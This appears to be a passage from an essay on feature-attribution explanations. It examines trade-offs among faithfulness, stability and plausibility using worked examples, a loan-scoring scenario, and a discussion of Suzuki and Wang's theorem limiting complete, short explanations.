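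Plausibility and stability can each fail while the gradient stays faithful. If the bank's model adds 4 points for each day since the applicant last visited a branch, the gradient is still exact and the same for everyone, but the loan officer will not believe it. If instead the score is 1 − max(0, 1 − x), where x is income, she may well accept that income stops counting beyond some level. But the gradient is 1 at x = 0.999 and 0 at x = 1.001, so a tiny raise changes the explanation completely.

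The conflict with plausibility has a simple lower bound. Let p be the per-unit scores that readers expect. The distance from the gradient to p cannot be longer than the route by way of some other attribution φ, so

‖φ − ∇f‖ + ‖φ − p‖ ≥ ‖∇f − p‖.

The right-hand side depends only on the model and what its readers expect. For the running example f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), the gradient is (4, 1). If readers expect (1, 4), the distance between the two is 4.24, so the faithfulness error and plausibility error of any attribution must add up to at least 4.24.

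Adding stability to the calculation has a surprising result. Suppose readers expect (1, 4) at every input, and a developer chooses the scores that minimise

‖φ − ∇f‖² + λ‖φ − p‖²,

where a larger λ gives more weight to plausibility. The solution is the weighted average φ = (∇f + λp)/(1 + λ). Since p never changes, averaging with it also shrinks every change in the gradient by a factor of 1 + λ.

| λ | Scores at (1,1) | Distance from the gradient | Distance from what readers expect | Max-sensitivity, r = 0.1 |
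|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 1) | 0 | 4.24 | 0.335 |
| 1/3 | (3.25, 1.75) | 1.06 | 3.18 | 0.251 |
| 1 | (2.5, 2.5) | 2.12 | 2.12 | 0.168 |
| No limit | (1, 4) | 4.24 | 0 | 0 |

Plausibility and stability both improve here, but only by making the explanations less faithful. A company that found its new explanations more stable and better liked might conclude that they were also more accurate, when they were only closer to what its customers already believed.

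Readers rarely expect exact numbers, so a more realistic test might check only the signs of attributions. At (1, −1.5), readers who expect both features to contribute positively would reject the running function's gradient, (−1, 1). They would accept occlusion, integrated gradients and the Shapley value, which all give x₁ the wrong local sign.

Human expectations alone cannot determine a faithful attribution, because they do not change with the model. The running function and the version with added humps, g, have gradients (4, 1) and (−4, −1) at (1,1). Only the gradient is locally quantitatively faithful, so no attribution can be faithful to both. Any scores chosen from expectations alone would be the same for both models and would be at least 4.12 away from one of the gradients. (The theorem of Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues shows that complete and linear attributions can have a similar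 blind spot.)

Wang and Wang argue informally for a related conclusion, that a faithful explanation is plausible only if the model works in a plausible way. They also claim that if the model is plausible, an unfaithful explanation will score badly on plausibility. Their own example of an edge detector contradicts this second claim, because the detector ignores the model and traces the outlines of objects, yet they say it would do well in the Pointing Game.

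Some researchers would ease the conflict by measuring stability differently. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object that existing measures largely ignore differences in the model's outputs, so researchers may blame an attribution method for a weakness of the network. They propose a new definition of similar inputs and a new metric. Their objection is fair if two neighbouring inputs receive very different outputs, but it does not help with 1 − max(0, 1 − x), whose outputs at 0.999 and 1.001 differ by only 0.001 while the gradient drops from 1 to 0.

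No published theorem appears to cover exactly faithfulness, stability and plausibility. The result of Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads on correlated features replaces plausibility with a requirement to rank every pair of features. No experiment appears to have measured all three properties on the same models either. Yeh and colleagues came fairly close. They measured infidelity and max-sensitivity for several image classifiers and ran a human study on others, but the study measured usefulness rather than plausibility. It is therefore unknown how often the three properties conflict in deployed models.

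### What the ways out cost

A developer can treat the properties as competing objectives and look for attributions that no other attribution beats on all of them. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) defined low sensitivity, high faithfulness and low complexity as criteria, but optimised them one at a time and left a joint search to future work. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* carries out such a search over faithfulness, robustness, smoothness and complexity, and lets the user choose the balance. It reports that SmoothGrad and LIME do not reliably reach the best available compromises, since neither optimises for them directly. On the running function, for example, SmoothGrad is less faithful than the gradient for very small changes and no more stable.

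A better search can avoid unnecessary losses, but it cannot remove the trade-off in the table above, where halving max-sensitivity moves the scores 2.12 away from the gradient. The right balance depends on the task. *Transparent Trade-offs* cites earlier work in which faithfulness mattered more than simplicity for auditing models, while robustness mattered more than faithfulness for reasoning about what would have happened with a different input.

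None of these objectives measures plausibility. Complexity comes closest, and *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) describes its premise that people find explanations with fewer features easier to understand. But a simple explanation can still be implausible. For example, a loan officer would not accept "days since last visit: 4 points each".

Changing to a smoother model makes the gradient more stable with no loss of faithfulness, but the new model may predict less well. Subhash and colleagues describe a penalty, proposed by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola in 2018, that adds the instability of a model's explanations to its training loss. A setting controls how much performance the developer gives up for stability. At the extreme, a bank could replace the function in the running example with its best linear fit. This fit has a constant gradient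 but is wrong by 1/4 on each of the four on/off outputs.

Developers can also try to make the model rely on evidence that people recognise. Jacovi and Goldberg report how error rates change when a text classifier is restricted to a short highlight, often about as long as the ones that people mark, compared with a similar model that reads the whole text. With FRESH, which trains the selector and the predictor separately, errors rose by 90% on short film-review sentences and by 50% on news stories, but did not rise on a reading-comprehension dataset. (A 90% increase would turn an error rate of 10% into 19%.) With another method, they rose by 160% on a set of longer film reviews. The effect varies widely, but some of these numbers come from earlier papers that used different architectures, so we can't tell from them which method increases errors least.

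These figures measure the performance lost by reading less text, which may differ from the performance lost by training a model on human-marked evidence. The example of "Iran" and "disappointed" illustrates a risk of such training, which can make the visible evidence look like what a human would mark while the decision still depends on something else. The explanation then becomes more plausible and less informative.

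Jacovi and Goldberg's alternative is to make the prediction from the full text and then choose a highlight that leads to the same prediction by itself. This does not reduce accuracy, because the highlight plays no part in the original prediction. However, the highlight shows only that its words are enough for the prediction. The model may have relied on other words as well, and several different highlights may pass the same check.

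If retraining keeps reversing the order of two correlated features, the bank can report a tie. Caraker and colleagues calculate that when training treats two features alike, any fixed order agrees with at most half of the models, which is no better than tossing a coin. A tie avoids this false precision, but it doesn't tell the applicant which feature counted more in the model that refused her.

To address instability between inputs, the bank could report the range of the gradient over nearby applications. Within 0.1 of x = 0.999, the slope of 1 − max(0, 1 − x) takes the values 0 and 1. Reporting both is accurate for the whole neighbourhood, but the applicant then learns that more income might help a great deal or not at all, which she may find hard to use or even believe.

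### A four-way trade-off

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four conditions cannot all hold together, whatever the kind of explanation: the task is complex, the AI performs well, the explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can compute the AI's output probabilities from it to any precision. Since interpretability is hard to define, they replace it with shortness, which interpretability requires.

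For an input x and a desired output y, let Q(y|x) be the probability that the AI gives to y, and let e be a completely faithful explanation of what the AI does at x, with |e| characters of at most L bits each. Their theorem, with logarithms to base 2, is

−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c.

The conditional Kolmogorov complexity C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and c is a constant that does not depend on the AI, x or y. The term −log Q(y|x) is small when the AI performs well.

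The inequality can be read as a statement about compression. Anyone who has the explanation can compute the AI's probabilities and use them to encode y in about −log Q(y|x) bits, by giving likely outputs short codes. The explanation and the code together amount to a program that produces y, so they cannot be shorter than the shortest such program. The remaining term covers the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

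For example, suppose the shortest program for a good answer has 10,000 bits and the AI's performance term is 2,000 bits. The explanation then has to supply roughly the other 8,000 bits, which is about 1,140 characters at 7 bits per character, ignoring c.

People can read 1,140 characters, so the theorem does not rule out an interpretable explanation in this case. For any single answer y, C(y|x) is at most about the length of the answer, because a program can always produce y by spelling it out. For a bank's decision to approve or refuse, C(y|x) is at most a small constant, so the inequality barely constrains the explanation. It becomes restrictive for long outputs such as images, or when an explanation has to reproduce a very large number of decisions that follow no short rule.

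Randomness alone does not make explanations long. If the right answer is a sequence of coin tosses, it has high complexity, but even the best AI can only guess, so the performance term is equally high and a short explanation satisfies the inequality. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that the two terms can be close but show that they are not always close. They also accept that nobody can compute the complexity of a realistic task, so a developer cannot use the theorem to find out how long an explanation of her own model must be.

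Suzuki and Wang's trade-off also differs from the one between faithfulness, stability and plausibility. It does not involve stability, and it limits an explanation's length, which does not make the explanation plausible. Its form of faithfulness is far more demanding than any that feature attributions aim for, because it requires that the model can be reconstructed from the explanation. A gradient with 20 scores is short and locally quantitatively faithful however complicated the model is, and the theorem permits this because the model cannot be reconstructed from those scores. Zhang, He and colleagues' impossible trinity more closely resembles the conflict between the three properties, but it requires a list of the functions that count as readable, whereas Suzuki and Wang need only a measure of length.

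Suzuki and Wang conclude that developers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete. This advice is reasonable for chatbots and image generators, but it does not justify a bank giving an unfaithful attribution. The theorem concerns complete descriptions, and Suzuki and Wang leave limits on partial faithfulness to future work.
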